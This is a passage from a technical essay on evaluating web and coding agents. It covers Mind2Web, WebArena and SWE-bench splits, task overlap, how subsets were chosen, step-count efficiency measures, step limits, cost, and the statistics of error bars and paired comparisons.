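Deng and colleagues report 73 websites for the training tasks and another 73 for the cross-domain set, which makes 146, but the whole dataset has only 137. The second figure is probably a mistake. Zheng and colleagues count 53 cross-domain websites in Multimodal-Mind2Web, their cleaned version of the dataset. They paired each stored page with its screenshot, and people checked that the page had rendered correctly and that the target element was visible. This cleaning reduced the three test sets from 1,341 tasks to 1,013.

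| Set | Original tasks | Cleaned tasks | Cleaned websites | Average actions per task | Average elements per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,009 | 1,009 | 73 | 7.7 | 602 |
| Cross-task | 252 | 177 | 64 | 7.6 | 607 |
| Cross-website | 177 | 142 | 10 | 7.2 | 612 |
| Cross-domain | 912 | 694 | 53 | 5.9 | 494 |

The averages are for the cleaned version. The cross-task websites are also in the training set, so the cleaned version has 73 + 10 + 53 = 136 websites, one fewer than the original.

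The cross-website set in the original Mind2Web and the cross-task set in the cleaned version both contain 177 tasks, so they are easy to confuse. Verma and colleagues, however, report 174 tasks for the cleaned cross-task set. A published score should therefore come with the names of both the version and the split.

### What a new website costs

Deng and colleagues tested several models with their MindAct scaffold. The table gives the models' step success rates.

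| Model | Trained on Mind2Web? | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-B | Yes | 41.0% | 29.5% | 31.6% |
| Flan-T5-L | Yes | 50.3% | 35.3% | 37.3% |
| Flan-T5-XL | Yes | 52.0% | 38.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | No, three examples in the prompt | 17.4% | 16.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4 (50 tasks per set) | No, three examples in the prompt | 36.2% | 30.1% | 26.4% |

The trained models scored 11 to 15 points lower on new websites, but their scores didn't fall further when the domain was also new. Deng and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes mainly from differences in how websites look and work, not from their subject matter. A language model may infer from common sense that booking an appointment means choosing a place, date and time, but it still has to find the right controls on an unfamiliar page.

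The cross-domain tasks are easier in other ways, which weakens the evidence that a new domain adds little difficulty. In the cleaned version, their pages have about a fifth fewer elements than the cross-website pages, and the tasks are shorter. GPT-3.5, which hadn't trained on any of the sites, did best on the cross-domain set. Easier pages could therefore be offsetting a real drop in performance from changing domain. GPT-4 did worst on that set, but it was tested on only 50 tasks from each set.

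The cross-website set has a different weakness. It covers only ten websites, so two or three awkward ones could pull down the average.

The models passed too few tasks for whole-task scores to show how much performance drops on new websites. Flan-T5-XL passed 13 of the 252 cross-task tasks and nine of the 177 cross-website tasks, or about 5% of each, which would suggest no drop. But Flan-T5-L passed 18 and two, and that fall from about 7% to 1% would suggest a large one.

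### The flatter profile of GPT-4V

Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on the cleaned version and added GPT-4V, which had no training on Mind2Web.

| Model | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, trained on Mind2Web | 53.5% | 41.1% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4V, choosing from a list of elements | 40.2% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4V, with a person finding the element (30 tasks per set) | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

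Flan-T5-XL led the automatic version of GPT-4V by 13.3 points on familiar websites but by only 2.1 points in new domains. Zheng and colleagues conclude that training on recorded tasks is a good choice for an agent that only has to work on one website. They favour prompting a large model for an agent that has to work anywhere, since nobody can record tasks on every site.

GPT-4V also lost 7.8 points on the cross-website set, even though none of the sets contained sites it had met in Mind2Web training. Part of the loss may come from its scaffold. The list of elements came from MindAct's DeBERTa, which included the right element in 88.9% of cross-task steps in the original data but only 85.3% of cross-website steps. If GPT-4V's success fell in proportion, it would drop from 40.2% to

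$$40.2\% \times \frac{85.3}{88.9} \approx 38.6\%,$$

which explains only 1.6 of the 7.8 points.

The rest may be because the ten websites are harder to use. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did worse on them than on the cross-task set. So did GPT-4o in Verma and colleagues' tests, where it got 56.3% of cross-task steps right and 49.9% of cross-website steps. Models without any Mind2Web training lose up to 8 points on these websites, so the sites' absence from Flan-T5-XL's training data can't explain all of its 12- or 13-point loss.

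### Near-copies in the cross-task set

The cross-task scores may also overstate how well agents handle new tasks. Deng and colleagues acknowledged that the training data would probably include tasks similar to the test tasks, and Verma and colleagues found some that were very similar. One training task is "add Prometheus movie to watchlist", and one test task is "add The Wire to the watchlist". In another pair, the agent must find the cheapest flight from London to New York on one date and from New York to Toronto on another. An agent that has learned the clicks for the training task needs to change only the title, or the cities and the date.

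Verma and colleagues looked for such pairs with *Jaccard similarity*. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of different words in two task descriptions, then

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The two flight tasks share eight of their 16 distinct words, so their similarity is 0.5. The watchlist tasks share three of seven, which gives only 0.43, although the agent does almost exactly the same thing in both. Counting shared words can therefore miss tasks that are alike in practice. Verma and colleagues call the overlap substantial and give examples but no percentage, so it isn't clear how much it raised earlier scores.

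To repair the split, they pooled the training and cross-task tasks and compared every pair on the same website. They scored each task by its similarity to the closest other task on that site. They then put the lowest-scoring tasks in a new cross-task set and the rest in a new training set, keeping both sets at their original sizes. Afterwards, even the most similar pairs were quite different. In one pair, for example, one task was to find events at Six Flags parks in Texas and the other was to find artists called Smith.

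This makes it harder to pass by repeating a learned sequence of clicks. But it also fills the test set with each website's most unusual tasks, which may be harder than a random sample even for a model that has never seen the training data. Scores on the repaired set aren't comparable with scores on the original.

### When the labels still mean something

A Mind2Web task is "cross-website" only relative to a particular training set. When a company trains a model on a large, undisclosed part of the web, nobody outside can tell which of Mind2Web's websites are new to it. Deng and colleagues chose popular sites, so the model's training data probably includes pages from many of them, along with help articles and forum posts about how to use them. It may also include Mind2Web's public data. For such a model, the three test sets are only collections of tasks that differ in difficulty.

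The labels become useful again when researchers train the model on Mind2Web's training set themselves and compare its performance before and after training. Verma and colleagues did this with CogAgent, an open model that works from screenshots. The table gives its step success rates on their repaired split.

| CogAgent | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on Mind2Web | 25.11% | 21.29% | 23.32% |
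| After training on Mind2Web | 54.43% | 47.14% | 55.71% |
| Gain in points | 29.32 | 25.85 | 32.39 |

Subtracting the earlier score removes much of the effect of differences in difficulty between the test sets. If CogAgent had mainly learned how particular websites work, it would have gained most on the cross-task set. It gained more in new domains, so most of what it learned must carry over to other sites. That could include a better understanding of web pages, but also Mind2Web's action format and the habits of the people who made the recordings. The three splits can't separate these, because all the test tasks come from the same dataset. Flan-T5-XL's poor results on live websites suggest that a gain within Mind2Web may not carry over to the open web.

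The splits can also test agents that keep a memory of earlier tasks, if researchers control what goes into it. *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes and improves its own memory program, which selects what to store from past tasks and what to retrieve for a new one. The researchers start with an empty memory, fill it from a benchmark's training tasks, and freeze it for the test.

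The memory raised the average success rate on Mind2Web and WebVoyager by 19.23 points with Qwen3-VL-32B and by 5.21 points with GPT-5.4-nano, compared with having no memory. This average can't show whether the memory helps only on websites that are already in it. Separate results for Mind2Web's three test sets could show this, because the memory contains tasks from the websites in the cross-task set but none from the websites in the other two.

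The split labels no longer apply if an agent studies the test websites beforehand. In one experiment, Verma and colleagues gave GPT-4o a recording of a person doing one task on a website, then tested it on that site's other tasks. Its task success rate on the cross-website set rose from 15.83% to 22.46%. This is a good test of how quickly an agent can learn a new site from an example, but not of how well it handles a site it knows nothing about. Zhu, Qi and colleagues' memory method is even further from the original meaning of "cross-task", because it drew on earlier attempts at the same 252 tasks.

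### WebArena's shared websites and templates

Researchers have also trained agents on WebArena's websites. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) classes WebArena as "in-domain" because its training data came from the same environment. It treats VisualWebArena as further from the training data because the tasks are different, and MiniWoB, a collection of 625 very simple web tasks, as further because the environment is different. VisualWebArena is only a partial change, since two of its three sites are a shop and a forum, as in WebArena.

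Dividing WebArena's own tasks at random would make a poor generalisation test. Suppose a researcher puts each task into the training half or the test half by tossing a coin. For a test task whose template has three other tasks, the chance that at least one of them is in the training half is

$$1-0.5^3=87.5\%.$$

If 80% of the tasks go into training, the chance rises to 99.2%. The agent would then usually have trained on the same sentence with different words in the blanks. ServiceNow labels every task in WebArena-Verified with its template's ID, so researchers can keep all the tasks from a template on the same side of the split. Both sides would still use the same websites, so the result would at best be comparable to Mind2Web's cross-task score.

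An agent can also learn about the sites without training on any tasks. In *WebATLAS* (Cheng, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), simple agents explore the websites before the test. A language model uses their records to write notes on where each click leads and on each site's rules, such as the date format it accepts. The main agent consults these notes when it chooses an action. It completed 63% of WebArena-Lite tasks, compared with 53.9% for the previous best agent.

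Cheng and colleagues gave the explorers no reward for completing tasks, so that nothing about the test would leak into the notes. They present the result as adaptation to unseen websites without site-specific training of the model. That description is fair when exploration begins, but by the time of the test the agent has notes on each site. Comparing it with an agent without notes shows how useful the notes are, rather than which agent copes better with an unfamiliar website.

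Newer benchmarks with self-hosted sites are better suited to a generalisation split. Kerboua and colleagues built WebArena-Pro with 300 tasks on 20 applications in six categories, enough to hold out several applications or a whole category. *TimeWarp* (2026) combines 231 goals with six versions of its web environment to make 1,386 tasks. Each goal is the same in every version, so a researcher could train an agent on some versions and test whether it still succeeds after a redesign. Its creators wrote every task by hand because they thought templates produced too many near-copies.

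### How the subsets were drawn

Published scores often come from part of a benchmark, usually because the full set is expensive to run or contains faulty tasks.

| Subset | Tasks | Drawn from | What the selection favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite | 165 | 812 WebArena tasks | Representative tasks on a single website |
| WebArena Verified Hard | 258, or 137 in the paper | 812 audited tasks | Tasks that agents often failed |
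| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 2,294 SWE-bench tasks | Self-contained bug fixes |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2,294 SWE-bench tasks | Clear issues and fair tests |

*VisualAgentBench* (2024) introduced WebArena-Lite. Its creators picked 165 tasks that they considered representative, repaired the checks for 30 of them by hand, and adapted the set for agents that work from screenshots. To simplify testing, they left out tasks that span several websites, which also makes the subset easier. For example, NorthCUA-Pro's score on the audited WebArena would rise from 73.9% to 76.3% without the 48 multi-site tasks.

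WebArena-Lite comes with training data. Five of its creators wrote about 40 task prototypes with programs that solve them, and used these to generate 1,186 training examples. The examples are from the same websites as the test, so an agent trained on them has already seen the sites it is tested on.

WebArena Verified Hard has two published sizes. The abstract of *WebArena Verified* gives 137 tasks and a cost saving of 83%, which is consistent with running 137 of the 812 tasks. The documentation for the released software, ServiceNow's *Hard Subset*, gives 258 tasks, and its per-site counts add up to that total. Anyone who follows the documentation to download the subset will probably get the larger version, so scores should be reported with the number of tasks.

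ServiceNow used runs by eight agents to find the hard tasks. A statistical model estimated how likely an agent was to succeed on each task after a given number of steps, and ranked the tasks by difficulty. ServiceNow then took up to three of the hardest tasks from each category on each site, or two if agents usually succeeded in that category. This kept some variety but also let in easier tasks, so only 48.1% of the subset has a predicted success rate of 20% or less.

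The Hard subset includes all 48 tasks that span several websites, which make up 19% of the subset but only 6% of the full benchmark. ServiceNow left out the tasks that use only the map, citing "contamination issues". Multi-site tasks therefore affect an agent's score more on the subset than on the full benchmark, and map use hardly affects its subset score.

Choosing tasks by past failures also puts the eight agents at a slight disadvantage. Some of their failures were bad luck but still helped to put tasks into the subset, so a new agent of the same ability would tend to do a little better on it.

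For SWE-bench Lite, Jimenez and colleagues chose 300 tasks from 11 of the 12 projects that were more self-contained and mostly about fixing bugs. They wanted a cheaper and less discouraging test for early systems. All six models they tested scored higher on Lite than on the full benchmark. GPT-4-turbo, for instance, scored 2.67% on Lite and 1.31% on the full benchmark.

None of these selection rules involves the agent's training data, so a subset isn't a generalisation split. An agent that has trained on hundreds of GitLab tasks may find a task in the Hard subset difficult but familiar. If an agent scores 70% on the full WebArena and 45% on the Hard subset, the drop shows that it does worse on tasks that other agents found hard, but not how it would do on another website.

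### SWE-bench's training data

The original SWE-bench separates training from testing by project. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 19,000 pairs of issues and fixes from 37 training projects. There are many more of these pairs than test tasks because they didn't need to include new tests. A development set of 225 tasks from six other projects is meant for adjusting an agent before the final test. One of the six, astroid, belongs to the same GitHub organisation as the test project Pylint, so even separate projects can share developers and conventions.

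Jimenez and colleagues trained SWE-Llama, a version of Meta's CodeLlama model, on the training data. They left out examples longer than 30,000 tokens, which reduced the 19,000 examples to about 10,000. When they gave each model exactly the files the human developer had edited, the larger SWE-Llama resolved 3.97% of the test issues and Claude 2 resolved 4.80%. The original CodeLlama usually produced placeholder text or unrelated code, so some of what SWE-Llama learned in training worked on new projects.

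SWE-Llama handled a change in the scaffold much worse. When a search program chose the files instead, its score fell to 0.70% and Claude 2's fell to 1.96%. The search often missed the right files, which hurt both models, but SWE-Llama had also learned to edit every file it was given, because every file it received in training had needed editing. A split by project can't reveal this problem if the training and test tasks use the same scaffold.

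SWE-Llama's results also don't show how much harder a new project is than a familiar one, because SWE-bench has no test tasks from the 37 training projects. Mind2Web's cross-task set makes that comparison possible for websites.

### Splits by project and by date

A researcher could make a similar comparison for software by training on some of the 12 projects and testing on the others. But the projects differ too much in difficulty for their scores to be directly comparable. When given the right files, Claude 2 resolved 15.9% of the issues in Requests and 1.9% of those in SymPy.

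A better design would keep the test tasks the same and change the training data. For example, the original SWE-bench has 619 Django tasks that aren't in SWE-bench Verified. A researcher could train one copy of a model on some of these and another copy on the same number of tasks from other projects, then test both on Django tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The difference between their scores would show how much practice on Django helps. The Django training tasks would have to be older than the test tasks, because later versions of the code already contain the earlier fixes.

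This would measure only the effect of the extra training. The underlying model was probably already trained on Django's code, as Wu and colleagues found for every closed model they analysed. Testing on code that can't be in a model's training data requires private projects or tasks created after that data ends.

In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues split the issues by date. Again given the right files, Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the issues from before 2023 and 4.23% of the later ones, while the larger SWE-Llama resolved 3.98% and 3.85%. They took these small differences as a sign that models weren't just reproducing newer versions of the code. But with success rates this low, a few tasks could create or hide a difference. GPT-4's rate fell from 1.96% to zero, but it ran on only a quarter of the benchmark.

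The same split no longer works for current models, because the tasks date from 2023 or earlier and so are all older than the end of the models' training data. Jimenez and colleagues designed their collection method so that others could keep adding new issues. A fresh set would still need a comparison, since new issues may be harder than old ones for reasons unrelated to memory. An older model, whose training data ended before either set of tasks, could provide it. If $s$ is the newer model's success rate and $r$ is the older model's,

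$$\text{advantage on old tasks}=(s_{\text{old}}-s_{\text{new}})-(r_{\text{old}}-r_{\text{new}}).$$

Suppose the newer model resolves 80% of the old tasks and 65% of the new ones, while the older model resolves 50% and 45%. The newer model drops 15 points and the older one drops 5. Harder tasks probably account for 5 of the newer model's 15 points, and the other 10 may come from having seen the old code. This calculation assumes that harder tasks lower both models' scores by the same number of points. It works best with two models of similar strength, which are hard to find when one is several years older than the other.

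## What does step count say about an agent?

A success rate doesn't measure how much work an agent did. Two agents can both find the date of the last shampoo order, one in five steps and the other in 25 because it opened every page of the account first. So researchers often report the average number of steps as a measure of efficiency.

### The case for fewer steps

Each step of a web agent takes time and money because the model has to process the current page and the run's history every time it chooses an action (*Skim*, 2026). The history keeps growing, so late steps tend to take more of both than early ones.

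Each step is also another chance to make a mistake, which costs most when an agent can't recover from it.

Zhou and colleagues described step count as a fair way to compare agents with different designs. In WebArena, an agent can identify a button by its ID or by its position on the screen, but a click is one step either way. Researchers can therefore compare a model that reads text with one that uses screenshots. This works as long as both agents use WebArena's own actions, but many newer agents add others.

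### What one step can contain

Even a simple search can take one step or three. The original WebArena prompt defines "type" as also pressing Enter unless the model turns this off, so typing and submitting a search is a single step. An agent that copies a person's movements more closely might click the search box, type the words and press Enter.

Some agents do much more in one step than others. *WALT* (Prabhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the cheapest blue kayak on a classified-ads site, which takes more than eight steps of ordinary clicking and typing. WALT's agent can instead call a ready-made tool, `search(query='blue kayak', category='Boats', sort_by='price')`, which counts as one step.

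In *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), an agent writes its own tools as Python functions. One of them, `identify_pill`, opens a page on a medicines website, accepts the terms, enters a pill's imprint, colour and shape, and clicks "Search". The browser still carries out all these actions, but the agent makes only one call.

Other agents don't use a browser. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) distinguishes *browser agents*, which click and type, from *API agents*, which send structured requests to a site's server. In WebArena's task "Fork all repos from Facebook", an agent that can write code might copy every project with one short program, while a browser agent would need several clicks for each project.

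Bundling actions can save time and money because one model call replaces several. But the step count doesn't include preparing the tools. WALT's agents explore each website beforehand, then build and test their tools, and some tools took four attempts. SkillWeaver's agent went through 160 rounds of practice on each site. A tool can also call a model while it runs, and three of the nine tools that WALT built for the classified-ads site include at least one such step.

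### The count in each benchmark

The three benchmarks differ in who defines a step and in what determines how many an agent takes.

| Benchmark | Who defines a step | What determines the number |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | The benchmark, unless the scaffold adds actions | The agent, up to a limit |
| Mind2Web, offline | The benchmark | The reference trajectory |
| SWE-bench Verified | The scaffold | The agent, up to any limit in the scaffold |

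WebArena's checker doesn't count steps, so an agent can take any number up to the limit without affecting its score. In offline Mind2Web, every agent takes as many steps as the worker did in the recording. The average of 7.3 actions therefore describes the dataset and can't show that one agent is more efficient than another.

On SWE-bench Verified, a step in mini-SWE-agent is one command-line instruction. A single instruction could search SymPy for `kernS` and run the example from the issue, which might take two steps in a scaffold with separate tools for searching and running code. *EET* (2026) describes a method that counts each tool call as a turn. If a model makes three tool calls in one reply, that method counts three turns, while a scaffold that counts replies records one.

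### The efficiency score

Long tasks need more steps than short ones, so a plain average also depends on which tasks an agent attempts. Xue and colleagues adjusted for this on Online-Mind2Web, their live-website benchmark, by comparing each agent with a person. If an agent solves $n$ tasks, taking $a_i$ steps on task $i$ where a person needed $h_i$, its efficiency score is the average of the $n$ ratios:

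$$E=\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{a_1}{h_1}+\frac{a_2}{h_2}+\cdots+\frac{a_n}{h_n}\right).$$

An agent that takes nine steps where a person needed six has a ratio of 1.5 on that task. Lower scores are better.

On the tasks it solved, OpenAI's Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, while the other agents took about as many steps as a person on the tasks they solved. Operator's hardest tasks took up to 44 minutes, but it had the highest success rate, 61.3%.

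Some of Operator's extra steps were useful. In one task, it had to list black blazers in size M on a clothing site, but clicked blue by mistake. It noticed and corrected the error, which made its run longer but saved the task. Xue and colleagues found that the other agents tended to commit to one approach and got stuck when it didn't work.

The amount of a page shown in each screenshot can also affect an agent's step count. SeeAct and Agent-E received screenshots that extended beyond the visible part of the page, while Operator had to scroll. Scrolling is unlikely to be the main reason for Operator's high score, though, because Browser Use and Claude Computer Use also had to scroll and scored much lower.

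The efficiency score leaves out every failed run. For Browser Use, Claude Computer Use 3.7 and Operator, failed runs were nearly twice as long as successful ones, mainly because the agents repeated actions or ran into pop-ups. Operator failed 38.7% of the tasks, so if those runs were about twice as long, they contained over half of its steps.

### How a better agent can get a worse score

Leaving out failures can also reverse a comparison. Suppose two agents attempt ten easy tasks, which take a person 4 steps each, and ten hard ones, which take a person 12 each. Agents are limited to 40 steps per task.

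Agent A solves the easy tasks in 4 steps each but fails all the hard ones, reaching its 40-step limit every time. Agent B also solves the easy tasks in 4 steps each, and it solves the hard ones in 36.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Steps on easy tasks | 10 × 4 = 40 | 10 × 4 = 40 |
| Steps on hard tasks | 10 × 40 = 400 | 10 × 36 = 360 |
| Efficiency score | 1.0 | 2.0 |
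| Steps per solved task | 440 / 10 = 44 | 400 / 20 = 20 |

B's efficiency score averages ten ratios of 1 and ten ratios of 3. A scores better only because its average leaves out the ten tasks it failed. Both agents solved the easy tasks and were equally efficient on them.

Dividing all the steps, including those in failed runs, by the number of solved tasks corrects this, but an agent can lower the resulting figure by giving up early. If A stopped after five steps on each hard task, it would take 90 steps in total, or 9 per solved task, and would again look more efficient than B. A report of steps per solved task should therefore include the success rate.

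A small pilot in *AgentBetta* (2026) shows that a low number of model calls can be misleading. On eight SWE-bench Verified tasks with two attempts at each, AgentBetta made 35% fewer calls than another scaffold, SWE-agent. But AgentBetta succeeded in only one of its 16 runs, while SWE-agent succeeded in 12, so AgentBetta made nearly eight times as many calls per solved run. One success is too few for a precise ratio, but SWE-agent was clearly more efficient here.

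### Do longer runs fail more often?

An agent's failed runs are often longer than its successful ones. Agents take more steps on hard tasks and also fail them more often, so this pattern would appear even if the extra steps did no harm.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) separated these explanations in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, using 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. They first compared each agent's failures with its own successes, so the agent stayed the same but the tasks varied. They then compared agents that failed a task with agents that solved it. In this second comparison, the link between length and failure reversed, and successful runs tended to be longer than failed runs on the same task.

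The second comparison is between different agents, and the stronger ones may be more thorough, so it doesn't show that making an agent take more steps would help it. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents succeeded more often when they gathered information before editing and put more effort into testing their changes.

Agents can take nearly the same number of steps but work very differently and get different results. On one Django task, an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps and one using GPT-4 took 36, both with the same scaffold. Claude reproduced the bug, made one edit, checked it several times and solved the task. GPT-4 found the right file but edited it repeatedly, made 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed.

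Results from Prabhu and colleagues on the classified-ads tasks in VisualWebArena show that success can rise whether steps go up or down.

| Model and setup | Average steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.6 | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.5 | 52.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.9 | 57.5% |
| GPT-5-mini with a separate checker | 11.0 | 59.4% |
| GPT-5-mini with WALT's tools | 6.5 | 61.5% |

Of the three models without additions, GPT-4.1 took the fewest steps and had by far the lowest success rate. The separate checker, a second model that reviews whether the agent has really finished, added about two steps per task, and the success rate rose by 1.9 points. That is only four or five of the 234 tasks, so it could be chance. WALT's tools cut steps by 27% and raised the success rate by 4 points.

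### How step limits change success rates

An agent fails a task if it reaches the step limit before finishing, even if it would have succeeded with more steps. If the limit doesn't change how an agent works, its success rate with a limit of $L$ is the share of tasks it can solve in $L$ steps or fewer. In the example above, cutting the limit from 40 steps to 30 would lower B's success rate from 100% to 50%, because each hard task takes it 36 steps. A would still score 50%, so the two agents would appear equally good.

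Step limits affect some agents much more than others. In WebArena-Pro, Kerboua and colleagues allowed 50 browser actions per task. Agents using GenericAgent, a simple web scaffold, reached the limit in 52.2% of their failed runs. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can run other programs as well as use a browser, reached it in only 14.5% of theirs.

The same step limit didn't give these agents equal resources. Requests only to view the page didn't count as steps, and Claude Code made more than five of them per task. Kerboua and colleagues acknowledge that the agents also differed in token use, built-in tools and speed.

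A run that reaches the step limit may have been close to success or stuck. An agent using Kimi 3.1 Pro gathered the details for a sales order and filled in the form, but reached 50 steps before saving it, which might have taken only one more click. GenericAgent with Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76 of the 300 tasks and reached the limit in 155 of its 224 failures. If all 155 runs had eventually succeeded, its score would have been 77% instead of 25.3%. Without the limit, its score would fall between those two figures, and only a test with a higher limit could narrow the range.

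Published WebArena scores also come from runs with different step limits. WALT's agent had the original limit of 30 steps, while SkillWeaver's had only 10 and used an older model, GPT-4o instead of GPT-5. *WALT* reports their scores, 50.1% and 29.8%, in the same results table, but because of these differences, the 20-point gap doesn't measure how much better WALT's tools are.

A tight step limit can also exaggerate the benefit of bundling several actions into one step. SkillWeaver's functions raised its own agent's success rate from 22.6% to 29.8%. Some of that gain may have come from fitting longer tasks into ten steps. If so, the gain would be smaller with a limit of 30.

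Agents may also behave differently when they can see how much of their limit remains. In another set of coding tests, *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) allowed mini-SWE-agent 120 commands and showed the model how many it had used. Without this count, agents tended to use all their commands exploring and submit nothing. Two evaluations with the same limit could therefore produce different success rates if only one displayed the count.

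### Tokens, money and time

Step count can be a good guide to cost when the model and scaffold stay the same. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent on five SWE-bench Verified tasks and found a correlation of 0.953 between the number of turns and the cost of successful runs, both on a logarithmic scale.

Across different scaffolds, the relationship is much looser. The table shows totals from *EET* for three scaffolds with the same model, GPT-5-mini.

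| Scaffold | Model calls | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 4,500 | 38 million | $13.77 |
| Mini-SWE-agent | 7,250 | 92 million | $16.07 |
| Trae Agent | 58,607 | 1,825 million | $161.79 |

Trae Agent made 8 times as many calls as Mini-SWE-agent, used 20 times as many tokens and cost 10 times as much. All three ratios are correct, but they give different impressions of how much more work Trae Agent did.

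An agent that takes fewer steps can still cost more if it uses a different model. Among the coding agents in WebArena-Pro with a reported cost, the one using Qwen 3.8 Max Prime made the fewest tool calls, 28.1 per task, but was the most expensive, at $689 for 300 tasks. Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol made the most, 33.3 per task, and cost $166. Both costs include retries.

A token count reflects long pages and long reasoning, which a step count misses. But not all tokens cost the same. In Smékal's experiment, the model's output made up 2.7% of the tokens and 51.1% of the cost. Most of the other tokens were text the model had already processed, which the provider stored and charged for at a lower rate. An agent that rereads a lot can therefore use more tokens than another and still cost less.

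Cost is the most useful measure for someone paying for the agent, and it combines differences in steps, tokens and models. But it changes with providers' prices, so a cost from 2025 may be out of date even if the agent would do the same work today. Publishing token counts by type lets others recalculate the cost.

Time matters most to a user who is waiting for the result. But it depends on how busy the provider's servers are and how fast the website loads, so two researchers can measure different times for identical runs. Any of these measures needs repeated runs, because an agent can take a different route each time.

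### How to report steps

A comparison of step counts should use the same tasks and the same definition of an action, include failed runs, and state the success rate and step limit. For the two invented agents, the report would be "10 of 20 tasks solved in 440 browser actions" and "20 of 20 solved in 400", with a limit of 40 actions per task. If an agent uses tools that bundle several actions, researchers can report both the number of calls it made and the number of browser actions those calls carried out.

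## When does a higher success rate mean a better agent?

Suppose one agent passes 82% of a benchmark's tasks and another passes 78%. The first may be the better agent, but its lead could also come from tasks that happened to favor it, a lucky run, a scaffold that suits its model, or a bigger budget. Researchers can check each of these explanations, often with data they already have.

### How far chance can move a score

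Few people care whether an agent can fix 500 particular bugs that developers fixed years ago. They want to know how it would do on similar bugs, and for that purpose the 500 tasks are a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool. If an agent passes a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, the *standard error* is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

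This is the typical distance between the agent's score and its success rate on the whole pool. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. For an agent that passes 80% of SWE-bench Verified,

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{500}}\approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 percentage points, so its success rate on the pool is plausibly anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%.

| Test | Tasks | Score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
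| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 80% | ±3.5 points |
| WebArena | 812 | 60% | ±3.4 points |
| Mind2Web, cleaned cross-website set | 142 | 40% | ±8.1 points |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 54% | ±13.8 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks, so scores on small subsets are less precise. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used SWE-bench Verified Mini, a random selection of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Four agents tied for first place with 54%, and three more scored 50%, a difference of two tasks.

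The margin of error covers only random sampling variation, so it would be the same size even if the checker made many mistakes or the model had memorised half the answers.

### Tasks that come in families

The formula assumes that each task is a separate draw. But an agent that can do one task from a WebArena template has a better than usual chance of doing the others. If each template has $m$ tasks, and the correlation between the results of two tasks from the same template is $\rho$, the margin grows by a factor of

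$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 3.4 tasks per template and a correlation of 0.5 between results on tasks from the same template, the margin of error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2.2}$, or about 1.5. For a 60% score on WebArena, it widens from 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points, the same margin that about 370 independent tasks would give.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and it will differ between agents. With the individual results, nobody has to assume it. Miller gives a formula that estimates the standard error directly, where $s_{ic}$ is the result of task $i$ in family $c$ and $\bar s$ is the agent's overall score:

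$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2=SE^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}(s_{ic}-\bar s)(s_{jc}-\bar s).$$

Each product is positive when two tasks from a family have the same result and negative when their results differ. This correction tripled the standard error on one reading test with several questions about each passage, but increased it by only 10% on another.

SWE-bench Verified has no templates, but its 500 tasks come from 12 projects, and nearly half the tasks come from Django. The margin of 3.5 points is reasonable for more bugs from the same mix of projects. For Python projects in general, the uncertainty is larger because the effective sample size is closer to 12 than to 500.

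Published margins of error are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that applied here, a stated margin of 3.5 points should be between 5.8 and 8.8 points.

### Comparing two agents task by task

If the earlier agents, A with 82% and B with 78%, both ran on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, their margins of error would be 3.4 and 3.6 points, so their ranges would overlap. If we treat the scores as two unrelated samples, the standard error of A's lead is $\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}$, which gives a lead of 4.0 points with a margin of 5.0. Because the margin is larger than the lead, we couldn't tell which agent is better.

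The two agents' results are related because both agents attempted the same tasks. If the set happened to contain many easy bugs, both agents' scores would be higher. Miller therefore recommends analyzing the difference between their scores on each task.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 370 | 40 |
| A fails | 20 | 70 |

On 440 tasks the agents had the same result, and these tasks don't favour either agent. A's lead comes from the other 60, which it won 40 to 20. If $b$ is the number of tasks that only A passed and $c$ the number that only B passed, the standard error of the lead is

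$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} .$$

Here it is 1.5 points, which gives a margin of 3.0 points. A's lead of 4.0 points is larger than that, so A is probably better on tasks like these.

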